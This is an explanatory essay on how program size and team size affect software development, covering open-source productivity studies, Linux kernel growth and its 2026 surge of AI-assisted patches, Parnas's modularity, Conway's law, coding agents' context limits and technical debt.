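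Almost two years later, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues reported the opposite from 58 projects with more than 580,000 commits. They measured output by the number of characters changed and counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as part of the team. According to the summary in Maillart and Sornette's *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), output per team member was proportional to team size to the power −0.86, so doubling a team would cut output per member by about 45% and raise total output by only 10%. When Scholtes and colleagues divided output only among people active that week, the exponent was −0.36, or a 22% fall in output per member with each doubling.

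Maillart and Sornette attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of projects and the use of averages. Scholtes and colleagues chose only projects with more than 50 contributors, while 134 of the original 164 projects had fewer. Maillart and Sornette argue that larger groups bring gains only up to about 30 to 50 people working at the same time.

*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this explanation by applying each research team's method to the other's projects. The table shows the number of projects whose output grew faster than team size.

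| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The method mattered more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman found that Sornette and colleagues had apparently kept only periods in which the relationship was statistically significant, which tends to discard periods when output hardly rose with team size. Scholtes and colleagues had included each project's first months, when a few programmers often upload a lot of code they had written earlier, which makes small teams look very productive. Correcting for both problems reduced the gap between the methods from 85 percentage points to 49.

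Some of the remaining gap may come from how each method defines a team. In the weeks before a release, more people may be active and each may do more, so five-day windows could show high output per person even if group size had no effect. A 295-day window instead lowers measured output per person, because someone who worked for one week still counts as a team member for most of a year.

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, chose 201 projects to cover team sizes from 2 to 1,711 more evenly. They measured output in eight ways, counting output and team members over the same 42-week periods. Output per person fell with team size on every measure, but team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation, so it predicts a given team's productivity poorly. The researchers then controlled for how many colleagues' code each person edited and what share of each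 person's edits were to other people's code. With both held constant, doubling the team was associated with a 22 to 30% fall in output per person. Output was also lower when a larger share of edits were to other people's code.

This seems to be the best evidence of the three, partly because it doesn't depend on a sample of mostly small or mostly large teams. But it supports a weaker claim than Brooks's law. If output per person falls by 22 to 30% when a team doubles, the team still produces 40 to 56% more. Brooks's law requires total progress to fall, at least for a while, after people join a late project. None of the open-source studies tested that, and volunteer projects often have no firm deadline.

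### Which costs depend on people

Training uses up working time largely because people learn slowly. If a newcomer could read the whole program in an hour, without a teacher, the term (*k* + *m*)*t* in the break-even formula would fall almost to zero. The losses from staff turnover in Abdel-Hamid's simulation would mostly disappear if workers never left or if their replacements knew everything they had known. People may also make less effort in larger groups, which could reduce output regardless of the program.

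The time a team spends communicating depends on both the people and the program. The hour a week for each pair reflects how slowly people talk and read. If each pair needed only six minutes, the team with the most programming time would have about 200 members instead of 20. Faster communication raises the limit on useful team size but does not remove it, as long as every pair has to communicate. How many pairs have to communicate depends on the links between the parts of the program they are working on.

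The lower output of people who edit others' code could also have either kind of cause. They may need time to understand unfamiliar code, and a faster reader would need less time. But if the original programmer never recorded why the code works as it does, reading faster won't recover the reason.

Faster workers would finish sequential work sooner, but adding more workers to any group wouldn't help. Any group that divides one design also has to keep its parts consistent. If one worker writes the shop's billing module assuming that prices include tax, while another writes the pricing module assuming that they don't, the bills will be wrong. They can agree on an interface first, wait for each other or fix the mismatch later, but each takes time. Teams of coding agents face the same choice, because agents working at the same time can't see decisions the others haven't made yet. A single worker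 fast enough to write the whole program could avoid this coordination, but would still have to check how the modules affect one another.

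## The Linux kernel: faster growth at greater size

The Linux kernel is the best-known example of a program whose growth sped up as it got larger. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and allocates memory and processor time. Linus Torvalds began writing Linux in 1991, and thousands of volunteers and company employees have added to it since. All its releases are public, so researchers could study it in far more detail than OS/360.

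### Godfrey and Tu's measurements

*Evolution in Open Source Software* (Godfrey and Tu, 2000) covered 96 versions of the kernel, from March 1994 to January 2000. Godfrey and Tu found superlinear growth, which means that the amount of code added per day rose over time. They had expected growth to slow, as Lehman's laws and Turski's inverse-square formula implied. They had also thought it would be hard to persuade volunteers to do dull work such as testing and restructuring.

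They mainly counted lines of code, leaving out comments and blank lines. The number of files, the number of functions and the size of the compressed download all gave similar curves. They plotted size against the date because Linux had parallel series of stable and development releases, so the releases did not form a single sequence. The development releases closely fitted the formula

size = 0.21*t*² + 252*t* + 90,055

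where *t* is the number of days since version 1.0 (R² of 0.997). The rate of growth on this curve is 0.42*t* + 252 lines a day. It starts at 252 and reaches about 1,150 by January 2000, when the kernel had about 1.6 million lines. But growth still slowed in proportion to size, from 0.28% a day to 0.07%. At the first rate a program doubles in about eight months, and at the second it takes more than two and a half years.

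Most of the growth was in device drivers, which made up more than 60% of the kernel by 2000. A driver translates standard requests into commands for a particular device, such as a network card, so it can be long and complicated without affecting other drivers much. Developers also kept old drivers in case someone still needed them. Much of the remaining code supported different kinds of processor. Godfrey and Tu found that any compiled version of the kernel was likely to use only 15 to 50% of the source files.

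Adding a driver is much like adding a module to the loosely coupled shop. Linux could therefore gain drivers quickly even if changes to its core were becoming harder.

### Other open-source programs

Robles, Amor and colleagues, in *Evolution and Growth in Large Libre Software Projects*, extended the measurements to December 2004, when the kernel had 4.15 million lines. They fitted a new quadratic curve and concluded that growth had accelerated since 2000, because the coefficient of *t*² had risen from 0.21 to 0.26. But the rest of the formula had also changed, and Godfrey and Tu's original formula gives 4.3 million lines for December 2004, so the kernel had roughly kept to the old curve.

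Robles and colleagues looked at each group of drivers separately and found that most grew at a constant rate. The total grew faster and faster because the number of groups kept rising. For example, if each group gains 100 lines a day and a new group starts every year, the drivers as a whole gain 100 lines a day in the first year and 1,000 in the tenth.

This doesn't explain all the growth, since two core directories, for the main kernel code and memory management, also grew superlinearly after 1995. Both were small, at under about 20,000 lines each.

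Linux's growth was unusual. Robles and colleagues also measured three related kernels, FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD. FreeBSD grew superlinearly until 2000 and roughly linearly after that. NetBSD grew by about 610 lines a day throughout, while OpenBSD grew steadily until 2001 and then twice lost large amounts of code. Of 18 other open-source programs, 16 grew roughly linearly. One of the exceptions, the email program Evolution, grew faster after a company assigned several developers to it, then more slowly after version 1.0.

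Even linear growth is faster than the inverse-square formula predicts. Robles and colleagues suggested that this might be because users of open-source programs do much of the testing and bug reporting that a company would have to pay for.

### Testing all eight laws

*The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* (Israeli and Feitelson, 2010) checked each of Lehman's laws against 810 versions of the kernel released between 1994 and 2008. Israeli and Feitelson relied mostly on inspecting graphs, because they thought the results of statistical tests would depend too much on how they defined each law.

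| Law | What Israeli and Feitelson found in Linux |
|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | Code for processors and devices, over half the kernel, grew along with the rest. |
| II. Increasing complexity | The total number of branches rose, but the average per function fell. |
| III. Self regulation | Large increases in size usually preceded small ones, which is indirect support. |
| IV. Conservation of organizational stability | More people contributed, but the pace of releases was fairly steady. |
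| V. Conservation of familiarity | Successive minor releases differed little, but major versions differed a lot. |
| VI. Continuing growth | Growth was superlinear until version 2.5, then closer to linear. |
| VII. Declining quality | Linux gained users, and its score on an index of maintainability rose. |
| VIII. Feedback system | The evidence was only anecdotal. |

The median cyclomatic complexity of the kernel's functions, which are small, named pieces of a program, fell from 4 in 1994 to 2 from 2003 onwards. The share of functions above McCabe's suggested limit of 10 fell from 15% to 8%. Both figures fell partly because programmers added many small functions. The number of functions scoring 50 or more rose from 15 in version 1.0 to about 400 in version 2.6, so the amount of difficult code grew even though it made up a smaller share of the whole.

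Programmers did simplify some of the code. One function that translated requests to devices had grown to a complexity score of almost 600. They replaced its long list of cases with a table, and its score dropped to 6. The drop exaggerates the improvement because the table still had to cover the same requests, though Israeli and Feitelson thought the new version was probably easier to understand. Their study did not measure coupling, which is more relevant to the interaction explanation.

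Their data on changed files are more relevant to a complexity brake. In OS/360, programmers handled a growing share of the modules with each release. In Linux, the share of files that programmers added, deleted or changed stayed fairly stable from the mid-1990s to 2003, although the kernel grew many times larger. If changes had been spreading further through the code, this share would probably have risen. The comparison is still imperfect because Linux development releases were often only days apart, while OS/360 releases usually took months.

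Linux developers ran into something like OS/360's limit on safe growth. Version 2.4 came out late because they had so many new features to test. From version 2.6 on, they released a new version every two or three months, which limited how much could change in each release.

### Does Linux refute Lehman?

Lehman and his colleagues called the Linux results an anomaly and asked for more research, according to Robles and colleagues. Lehman's objection to counting lines rather than modules makes little difference here, since Godfrey and Tu found that the numbers of source files and lines grew at roughly the same rate.

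A better defence is that Lehman was describing organisations of roughly constant size, while Linux kept attracting people. But the inverse-square formula still fails as a description of the whole kernel. Between 1994 and 2000 the kernel grew about 17-fold and its daily growth rose 4.5-fold. If the effort needed to add a given amount of code rose with the square of the kernel's size, total effort would have had to rise about 1,400-fold, yet the kernel's credits file listed only a little over 300 people in January 2000. If effort rose in proportion to size, as in the tightly coupled shop, total effort would have had to rise only 80-fold, which is less far-fetched.

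An increase in contributors could still have hidden a milder slowing effect. Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics* reports that 389 developers worked on version 2.6.11, from 2005, and 1,150 on version 2.6.30, from 2009. Israeli and Feitelson's graphs show nearly linear growth for most of this period. If the kernel gained code at a steady rate while the number of developers tripled, each developer was adding, on average, only about a third as much by the end. However, net growth doesn't count repairs and rewrites, so developers may have spent more of their time on existing code.

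Commit counts include that work. Jonathan Corbet publishes them for each release on the kernel news site LWN. The figures in the table below come from his *5.3 Kernel development cycle statistics* (2019), *Development statistics for 6.8* (2024) and *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026), except those in the last row, which come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (2026). The counts leave out merge commits, which only combine existing work.

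| Release | Year | Commits | Developers | Commits per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.15 | 2018 | 14,866 | 1,801 | 8.3 |
| 5.3 | 2019 | 14,435 | 1,846 | 7.8 |
| 6.8 | 2024 | 14,405 | 1,938 | 7.4 |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 2,362 | 6.0 |
| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 6.2 |

Corbet's *Statistics from the 3.7 development cycle* (2012) reports 9,153 commits for version 3.0, released in 2011. Commits per release had risen by version 4.15, then fell slightly between 4.15 and 7.0, while the number of developers rose by 31%. Commits per developer therefore fell by 27%, as expected if there were a complexity brake or if coordination took more effort.

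Newcomers may account for much of the more recent fall. Version 6.8 had 245 first-time contributors and version 7.3 had 807, and many people submit one small repair and never return. Average commits per developer fell by 16% between those releases. If every newcomer made exactly one commit, the average for established developers fell by only 3%, from 8.4 to 8.1. These averages also don't count any time that experienced developers spend reviewing other people's work.

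Linux is therefore strong evidence against the idea that large programs must grow more slowly, and against Turski's formula in particular. It is weaker evidence against a complexity brake, because nobody knows how many hours went into each change. The growth in drivers fits the interaction explanation quite well, since a program with few links between its parts should be able to grow without its growth slowing.

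### AI-written patches and the load on reviewers

In 2026 the number of changes going into the kernel rose sharply. Developers send their proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who each look after one part of the kernel. Each release cycle starts with a merge window of about two weeks, when Torvalds takes in the work that maintainers have approved. The following weeks are mainly for fixing bugs.

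Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes counts by the Linux news site Phoronix. The merge windows for versions 6.15 to 7.1 each brought in about 12,300 to 14,000 commits. The next three brought in 14,395, 16,267 and 19,671, the last for version 7.4, whose window closed on 1 November. These counts seem to include merge commits, so they are not comparable with Corbet's.

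The source code had reached 41.6 million lines, of which 31.4 million were neither comments nor blank. Godfrey and Tu's formula, which they fitted to the kernel's first six years, gives 32.9 million for the same date. The close match is partly luck, because growth did not follow the curve throughout and the modern count includes languages other than C. Line counts also vary between reports. Wallen's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* gives a higher total for that version than Phoronix's 41.0 million for version 7.3. Still, there is little sign that the kernel's size has stopped its growth.

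The number of lines is a poor measure of AI's contribution. About a third of the 7.4 patch consisted of definitions for AMD graphics hardware, which Torvalds told people to ignore. *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that he attributed the unusual number of commits mainly to AI tools. The tools had prompted many bug fixes and had also suggested a growing number of patches, which developers often rewrote. Torvalds also thought that some people had hurried to get their work into version 7.4 because they expected it to receive long-term support.

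The increase has added to reviewers' work. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, reported merging 632 patches with fixes and 648 patches for the next release during work on version 7.3. Between a third and a half of the second group looked to Kicinski like low-priority, AI-driven fixes, tidying and clarifications. Vaughan-Nichols reports that Kicinski described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". They were using several leading AI models to help with reviews, but Kicinski warned that "the LLMs can only do so much".

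This suggests that reviewers' time has become scarcer than programmers' time, at least in networking. Suppose a patch takes six hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing time to almost nothing, the same labour can produce up to four times as many patches, but only if the people who used to write patches can review them instead. If only a few maintainers know the code well enough to review it, they can review no more patches than before, and the extra ones pile up.

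Version 7.3 contained 32% more commits than version 7.0 had six months earlier, so reviewers' capacity has not yet firmly limited output. Reviewers may have worked longer hours, checked patches less carefully or received simpler ones. The number of merged patches also understates their workload, because they read the patches they reject too.

Stricter review can slow a project even without AI. In 2000 Godfrey and Tu noted that FreeBSD's developers examined contributions more closely and tested them more thoroughly than Linux's did. They thought this was why FreeBSD developed more slowly and supported fewer devices.

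Review takes time partly because of human limits and partly because of how the program is built. A maintainer has to read the patch, recall how the surrounding code works and decide whether to trust the person who sent it. An AI reviewer with a better memory might do much of this faster. But any reviewer, human or AI, also has to find out what else the patch could break, and the amount of work this takes depends on how closely the code is linked. Finding this out should be easier for a driver than for the memory-management code, which the rest of the kernel relies on.

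The surge may not last if AI tools are mostly clearing a backlog of old bugs. LWN reported that 16 commits in version 6.16 fixed bugs at least as old as the kernel's current change history, which began about 20 years earlier. If, for example, the kernel contained 10,000 hidden bugs, AI tools found a fifth of them each release cycle, and programmers introduced 500 more each cycle, the tools would find 2,000 bugs in the first cycle, about 1,000 in the sixth, and eventually about 500 per cycle. But better tools could find bugs that earlier ones missed, and there is no natural limit to how much code people can tidy.

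Torvalds hopes that the size of the 7.4 merge window means AI-assisted fixes are becoming an ordinary part of development. He prefers to receive them during the merge window rather than late in the cycle. If developers have started sending fixes earlier, part of the jump in version 7.4 is only a change in timing. The merge-window counts alone show no sign of a peak, since each of the last two increases was larger than the one before. A better test will be whether the total for each full release cycle keeps rising and whether maintainers can keep up.

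## Modularity and Conway's law

Linux could gain drivers quickly because drivers have few links to one another, but dividing a program into modules does not guarantee such independence. By 1972 programmers could write a module without knowing much about the others and replace it without reassembling the whole system. Yet David Parnas, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) that the systems most often cited as troubled were highly modular. He thought programmers were putting the boundaries between modules in the wrong places.

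### Two ways to build an index

Parnas's example was a program that makes a keyword-in-context index, which lists each line of a text once for every word in it. The program repeatedly moves the first word of a line to the end, then sorts the results alphabetically. For the line "large programs decay", it adds "programs decay large" and "decay large programs", so a reader can find the line by any of its three words. A good programmer could write this in a week or two, but Parnas treated it as if it were a large project.

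The conventional design follows the order of processing. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each unit of storage. A shift module makes a table of where each shifted line begins, an alphabetizing module makes a sorted version of that table, and an output module prints the index. A fifth module runs the others in turn. All five depend on the format of the stored lines.

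Parnas's design has a separate module for storing lines, and the other modules don't depend on how it stores them. To get the third character of the second word of line 40, they call a function. The shift module has a similar function for shifted lines. It can store all the shifted lines in advance or compute each character on request, without any change to the modules that call it.

Parnas listed five decisions that programmers might later want to change:

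| Change | Modules to edit in the conventional design | Modules to edit in Parnas's design |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all lines in main memory | All five | Line storage |
| Stop packing four characters together | All five | Line storage |
| Store the shifted lines instead of a table of positions | Shift, alphabetizing, output | Shift |
| Sort the list gradually instead of all at once | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizing |

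Making each change once takes 16 module edits in the conventional design and five in Parnas's. He derived the rule of information hiding from this comparison. Under this rule, designers start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then give each module one of them to hide from the rest. Each module's interface should reveal as little as possible about its inner workings.

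Information hiding makes a change easier if the designer foresaw it. Parnas chose the five changes himself, and his design suits them well. If a customer instead wanted each index entry to show the page that the line came from, four of the six modules would have to change. The input module would have to read the page number, line storage would have to keep it, the shift module pass it on, and the output module print it.

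The two designs can use the same algorithms, and Parnas noted that they could even be identical once assembled into a running program. They differ in their source code, so the difference matters only to people who write, read or change it. The groups writing the modules in the conventional design must first work out the table formats together. In Parnas's design, they only have to agree on the functions' names, inputs and outputs, so they can start separate work much sooner. He also thought his design was easier to understand one module at a time, but called this a "subjective judgment". Students had used the design successfully in class projects, though he gave no figures for how long changes took.

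### Conway's argument

Module boundaries often follow the boundaries between teams. In 1968, the programmer Melvin Conway argued in the computing magazine *Datamation* that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. The *Harvard Business Review* had rejected his article because, as Conway recalls, he had not proved his thesis. Brooks later named the idea Conway's law.

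The article, reprinted in Softpanorama's *Conway law*, starts from the fact that each part of a system has a group that designed it. If two parts communicate, the groups that designed them must have communicated to agree on an interface. If two parts do not communicate, their designers had nothing to agree on. A diagram of the links between parts therefore matches a diagram of the links between groups, except that all the parts designed by one group merge into a single point in the second diagram.

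This argument shows that the two diagrams should match, but not which one shapes the other. Conway thought the organisation often came first. Managers have to assign people to groups while the design is still a rough idea, and this rules out any design that would need close contact between groups that rarely talk. In one of his examples, a research contractor put five people on a COBOL compiler and three on an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. But the contractor had assigned staff by the expected difficulty of each job, so the COBOL compiler might have needed more phases anyway.

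Conway's argument also assumes that every interface requires negotiation. A programmer can read another group's code and call it without ever speaking to them.

Conway used the law to explain why the designs of large systems tend to fragment during development. When a system becomes too much for its first designer to understand, the designer can either simplify it or delegate parts of it to others. Managers push for delegation because they will be blamed if they miss a deadline without having used all their staff. The larger team then has to restrict communication to get any work done, and the design fragments in the same way. On this account, some of the complexity of large programs comes from adding people to cope with complexity. A designer that could understand more of the system at once would not need to delegate so early.

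### How well organisations match their products

Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The Mirroring Hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies of whether the links within a product match the ties between the people who make it, such as talking to each other, working at the same site or having the same employer. Of the descriptive studies of firms and industries, 70% strongly supported a match, 22% partly supported it and 8% did not. But of the descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, most of which produced software, 56% did not support a match. Colfer and Baldwin attribute this to digital tools that give people new ways to coordinate. For example, a contributor can see a stranger's change in the shared code and test against it without exchanging a message.

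A close match between a firm's structure and its current product can also keep the firm from noticing a better way to arrange the product's parts. Henderson and Clark found this among makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips. Each new generation of equipment linked the components differently, and each time the leading firms lost their position. Colfer and Baldwin suggest that people in fast-moving industries should know about more of the system than they work on.

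They explain the match between a system's structure and its organization's as a way of saving "scarce cognitive resources", and note that people don't need it for systems simple enough to understand as a whole. If they are right, a designer with more memory and attention than a person could do without it in larger systems.

How a company is organised also seems to be related to faults in its software. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) studied Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code and several thousand engineers. They took eight measures for each of its 3,404 binaries, or compiled program files, including how many engineers had edited the code, how many of them had since left, how often the code had been edited and how widely the edits were spread across the company. They used these measures to predict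 which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release, and compared the results with those of five other models.

| Basis of the prediction | Flagged binaries that were failure-prone | Failure-prone binaries that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity, including branch counts | 79.3% | 66.0% |
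| Links between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code that tests had run | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

For every 100 failure-prone binaries, the organisational model found 84 and raised about 13 false alarms, while the code complexity model found 66 and raised about 17.

The comparison is a little unfair because the number of edits is both an organisational measure and part of the model based on changed code. The study also doesn't show that poor organisation caused the failures. A tangled binary may need repairs from many groups, so the organisational measures may partly reflect tangled code that the other models missed. But the engineers' limited experience of the code is a plausible cause. Binaries that dated from earlier versions of Windows had an average of 31 engineers working on them, of whom only two had edited the same binary for Windows Server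 2003.

### How far a change can reach

The method that Sturtevant used to trace links between files starts from a dependency matrix. This is a grid with a row and a column for every source file, and a mark wherever the file in the row uses the file in the column. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, explain it with a system of six files:

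| File | Files it uses directly | Files whose changes could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| B | D | B, D |
| C | E | C, E, F |
| D | none | D |
| E | F | E, F |
| F | none | F |

File A never uses F directly, but a change to F could affect E, then C, then A. Squaring the matrix finds all chains of two links, cubing it finds all chains of three, and so on. Combining these chains with the direct links, and counting each file as affecting itself, gives 15 connected pairs out of 36, or 42%. This share is the system's propagation cost. A change to an average file could reach 42% of the system. If programmers removed the link between C and E, the propagation cost would fall to 11/36, or 31%, although four of the five direct links would remain.

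The same researchers had earlier used this method on Linux and the web browser Mozilla, whose code Netscape released to the public in 1998. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, found that the first public version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux. Later that year its programmers redesigned it to be more modular, and it became more modular than Linux. TIM Review (2009) points out that the comparison depended on choosing versions with similar numbers of source files.

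The change within Mozilla is the more informative result because it involved the same product. It suggests that programmers can deliberately undo tight coupling, and that neither a program's size nor the company it came from permanently fixes its structure. However, a lower propagation cost shows only that changes could spread less far. It doesn't show how much time the redesign saved on later changes, or whether that saving outweighed the work of redesigning.

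The 2012 study compared more programs, matching open-source products built by many scattered contributors with similar products built by firms or small, close teams.

| Type of program | Open project | Propagation cost | Firm or close team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
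| Operating system | Linux | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux (another version) | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The researchers matched XNU, the core of Apple's operating system, with a version of Linux that was about the same size and had nearly as many direct links per pair of files. Linux's propagation cost was less than a third of XNU's, so the arrangement of the links mattered more than their number. Gnumeric had the highest propagation cost of the open projects and was also the least open in practice, since one developer had made almost 40% of its changes and four had made about 70%. This fits Conway's law, but StarCalc, another spreadsheet, also had the highest figure in its group, so spreadsheets may be harder to divide.

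MacCormack and colleagues suggest several reasons for the overall pattern. People who rarely meet may create fewer links between their modules. The founders of open projects may deliberately choose modular designs so that strangers can contribute. Volunteers may also pick projects that are already modular, in which case the design shapes the organisation. Open projects often started later, so their developers could have learned from existing products. The study covers only five kinds of program, too few to separate these causes. Its results don't conflict with Colfer and Baldwin's finding about open projects, since an open program can be fairly modular overall while strangers work on closely linked parts of it.

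Like the coupling ratio that Neamtiu and colleagues used, propagation cost can stay the same while changes become harder. At 10%, a change to an average file could reach 100 files in a program of 1,000 and 1,000 files in a program of 10,000. To keep the reach at 100 files, programmers would have to cut the larger program's propagation cost to 1%. MacCormack and colleagues report that propagation cost stayed constant or fell as programs grew in every case they had examined. A careful designer has more to check after each change if it stays constant, as the interaction explanation predicts, but not if it falls in inverse proportion to program size. In Solaris, which had about 12,000 files, a change to an average file could reach about 2,700. Most changes affect far fewer files because they don't alter anything that other files rely on.

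### The limits of modularity

Even a careful designer can choose the wrong interface. Parnas found that he had made this mistake by specifying the order in which the shift module supplied the shifted lines. This ruled out a version of the program in which the shift module produced the lines in alphabetical order, so that the alphabetizing module did not need to sort them. Correcting such a mistake can take a lot of work, because every module that uses the interface may need to change. Conway noticed a similar problem with teams. Who needs to talk to whom depends on the current design, so a better design may require a reorganization, and people find it painful to abandon what they have made.

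Users may also rely on details that the interface was supposed to hide. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, a programmer's blog post, cites Hyrum's law, which holds that with enough users, every observable behavior of a program will have somebody depending on it. Suppose the index program happens to print identical lines in the order it read them. If a customer's software relies on this order, a new sorting method could break that software without violating any written specification.

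Speed often depends on several modules at once. A text of 1,000 lines with eight words each produces 8,000 shifted lines, and sorting them takes roughly 100,000 comparisons. If each comparison reads five characters from each of two lines, Parnas's design makes about a million function calls, or about two million if the shift module gets each character from line storage. The conventional design reads characters directly from memory. Parnas proposed a tool to insert the code for short functions wherever the program called them, and modern compilers do much of this automatically. MacCormack and colleagues found little evidence on whether modular programs generally have to be slower. They suspect that many programs are inefficient enough that they could be made both faster and more modular.

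Security is also hard to confine to one module. In the shop's order system, nine modules might protect customers' addresses while the tenth writes them to an unprotected log. Adding an eleventh module for security would help only if the other ten used it correctly.

Boundaries take work, because someone has to design, document and test each interface. Having fewer connections does not always make a system better. Sosa et al. (2011) found that systems with hubs (components with unusually many connections) tended to have few defects, and that there may be an ideal share of hubs. One possible reason for the low number of defects is that engineers can fix a fault once in a shared component instead of in several copies.

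### Modules for coding agents

Modularity helps people partly because human memory is limited. A coding agent, which is an AI model that reads, edits, runs and tests code over many steps, is also limited, because it can only take into account a certain amount of text at once, called its context window. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* argues that clear boundaries help agents for much the same reason they help people, because an agent then needs less text to make a change.

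Suppose a program has 1,000 files of 5,000 tokens each, tokens being the fragments of text that a model reads. An agent with a window of a million tokens can hold 200 files. If the propagation cost is 5%, a change to an average file could reach 50 files, and the agent can read them all. If the propagation cost is 40%, the change could reach 400 files, which is too many to fit. Even at 5%, the files won't fit once the program has grown to 10,000 files, because an average change could then reach 500. A larger window would postpone the problem, but it would have to keep growing with the program unless the propagation cost fell.

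An agent can search for the places that use a function and read only those. It can also rely on a module's interface without reading the code behind it, which is safe only if the interface covers everything that matters to its callers. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* and *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* suggest that heavily used files and very large ones still cause trouble for models. A more direct test of modularity's effect would be to give agents the same tasks in a modular and a tangled version of one program.

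Modularity would still save some work for an agent that could remember everything. Changing the storage format in the conventional index program requires edits to all five modules, however good the designer's memory is. A fast agent might make them in minutes, so the number of edits may matter less than the work of checking them. The blog post, written by someone who reviews changes to a million-line program more than 15 years old, points out that existing code, unlike new code, has already survived review, testing and real use. It says that the complexity of a review grows "exponentially" with the amount of changed code, because a reviewer has to consider how that code interacts with the rest of the system. The post offers no measurements, and if the work came from interactions between pairs of changed parts, it would grow only with the square of the size of the change.

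Conway's law may constrain agents less than it constrains people. Conway thought that larger organisations were less flexible, so their designs reflected their structure more closely. A company that found a better way to divide the program could reassign a hundred agents within minutes, and none of them would have a department to defend. But agents working at the same time still need agreed interfaces, as Parnas's programmers did. If the company divides the work before anyone understands the problem well, the program may end up with the wrong boundaries, as it might with human programmers.

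## Technical debt and the decay of a telephone switch

Programmers often learn how they should have organised a program only after customers start using it. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), Ward Cunningham compared shipping a program's first version to going into debt. His small team had built WyCash, which helped institutions manage short-term investments, by extending a working prototype. Releasing early sped up development, and the team could repay the debt by promptly rewriting the code. Until then, the extra time spent on "not-quite-right code" was the interest. Cunningham warned that too much unrevised code could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

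In a 2009 video, which Kim and Wang transcribed in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham said that many people had misunderstood the comparison. He meant releasing a program before the team fully understood the problem, then refactoring it to look "as if we had known what we were doing all along". He had never favoured writing careless code, which is harder to reorganise later. Even a designer with a perfect memory could run up the debt Cunningham described, because they might not learn what customers needed until after the release.

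Programmers now use the term more broadly. *Managing Technical Debt* extends it beyond first versions to other compromises between good engineering and pressures such as a shipping date. But careful teams also have debt because, according to *Technical Debt Quadrant*, even the best ones discover during a project what the design should have been.

### When a repair pays for itself

In *Technical Debt* (2019), the programmer Martin Fowler describes a feature that would take four days to add to a well-organised program but takes six in a confusing one, so the interest is two days per feature. The team could clean up the program in five days, or it could spend two extra days on a partial clean-up while building the first feature, which might cut the interest on later features to one day each. The table shows the total working days under each plan.

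| Features built | No repair | Full repair first | Partial repair with the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| 10 | 60 | 45 | 53 |

A repair that takes *P* days and saves *s* days on each later change breaks even after *P*/*s* changes. In this example that is 2.5, so the full repair saves time overall once the team builds a third feature. The partial repair is never the fastest plan, but it wastes less time than the full one if the team builds only one feature. Fowler generally recommends gradual repair, because programmers then do most of it in the code they change most often.

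The original shortcut can still have been a good decision. If it saved three days and the repair takes five, taking the shortcut and repairing it right after release adds two days of work. That is worthwhile if releasing the program three days earlier is worth more than those two days.

Repair also takes time from new features. If the next release is due in 12 days, a team that skips the repair finishes two features by then, while a team that repairs first finishes one and needs another day for the second. The team that repaired is ahead by day 17. A manager whose bosses look only at the next release therefore has a reason to neglect upkeep, as the managers in Belady and Lehman's simulation did. *Refactoring for changeability* (Geppert, Mockus and Röbler, 2005) describes a similar problem in large, old systems. Firms have to keep adding features and maintaining earlier releases, and they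 worry about breaking what works, so large repairs often seem too expensive and risky.

A designer who worked ten times as fast would cut both the repair time and the interest to a tenth, so the break-even point would still be 2.5 changes. But the repair would take half a day instead of five days, so a deadline would be less likely to rule it out.

### Fifteen years of changes to a telephone switch

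Eick, Graves and colleagues studied the software of the 5ESS, a switch that connects telephone calls, in *Does Code Decay?* (2001). More than 10,000 developers had worked on the software over about 15 years, and it had grown to about 100 million lines of source code. Almost all the developers felt that it was becoming harder to change.

Eick and colleagues called code decayed if it was harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the time it took and the quality of the result. Because the company had to meet fixed schedules and quality standards, the researchers expected decay to show up mainly as extra effort. The words "should be" exclude essential complexity, but it is hard to separate from decay in practice. For example, the switch's designers had assumed that telephones stay in one place. Supporting mobile phones was difficult partly because the task was new and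 partly because the old design didn't suit it.

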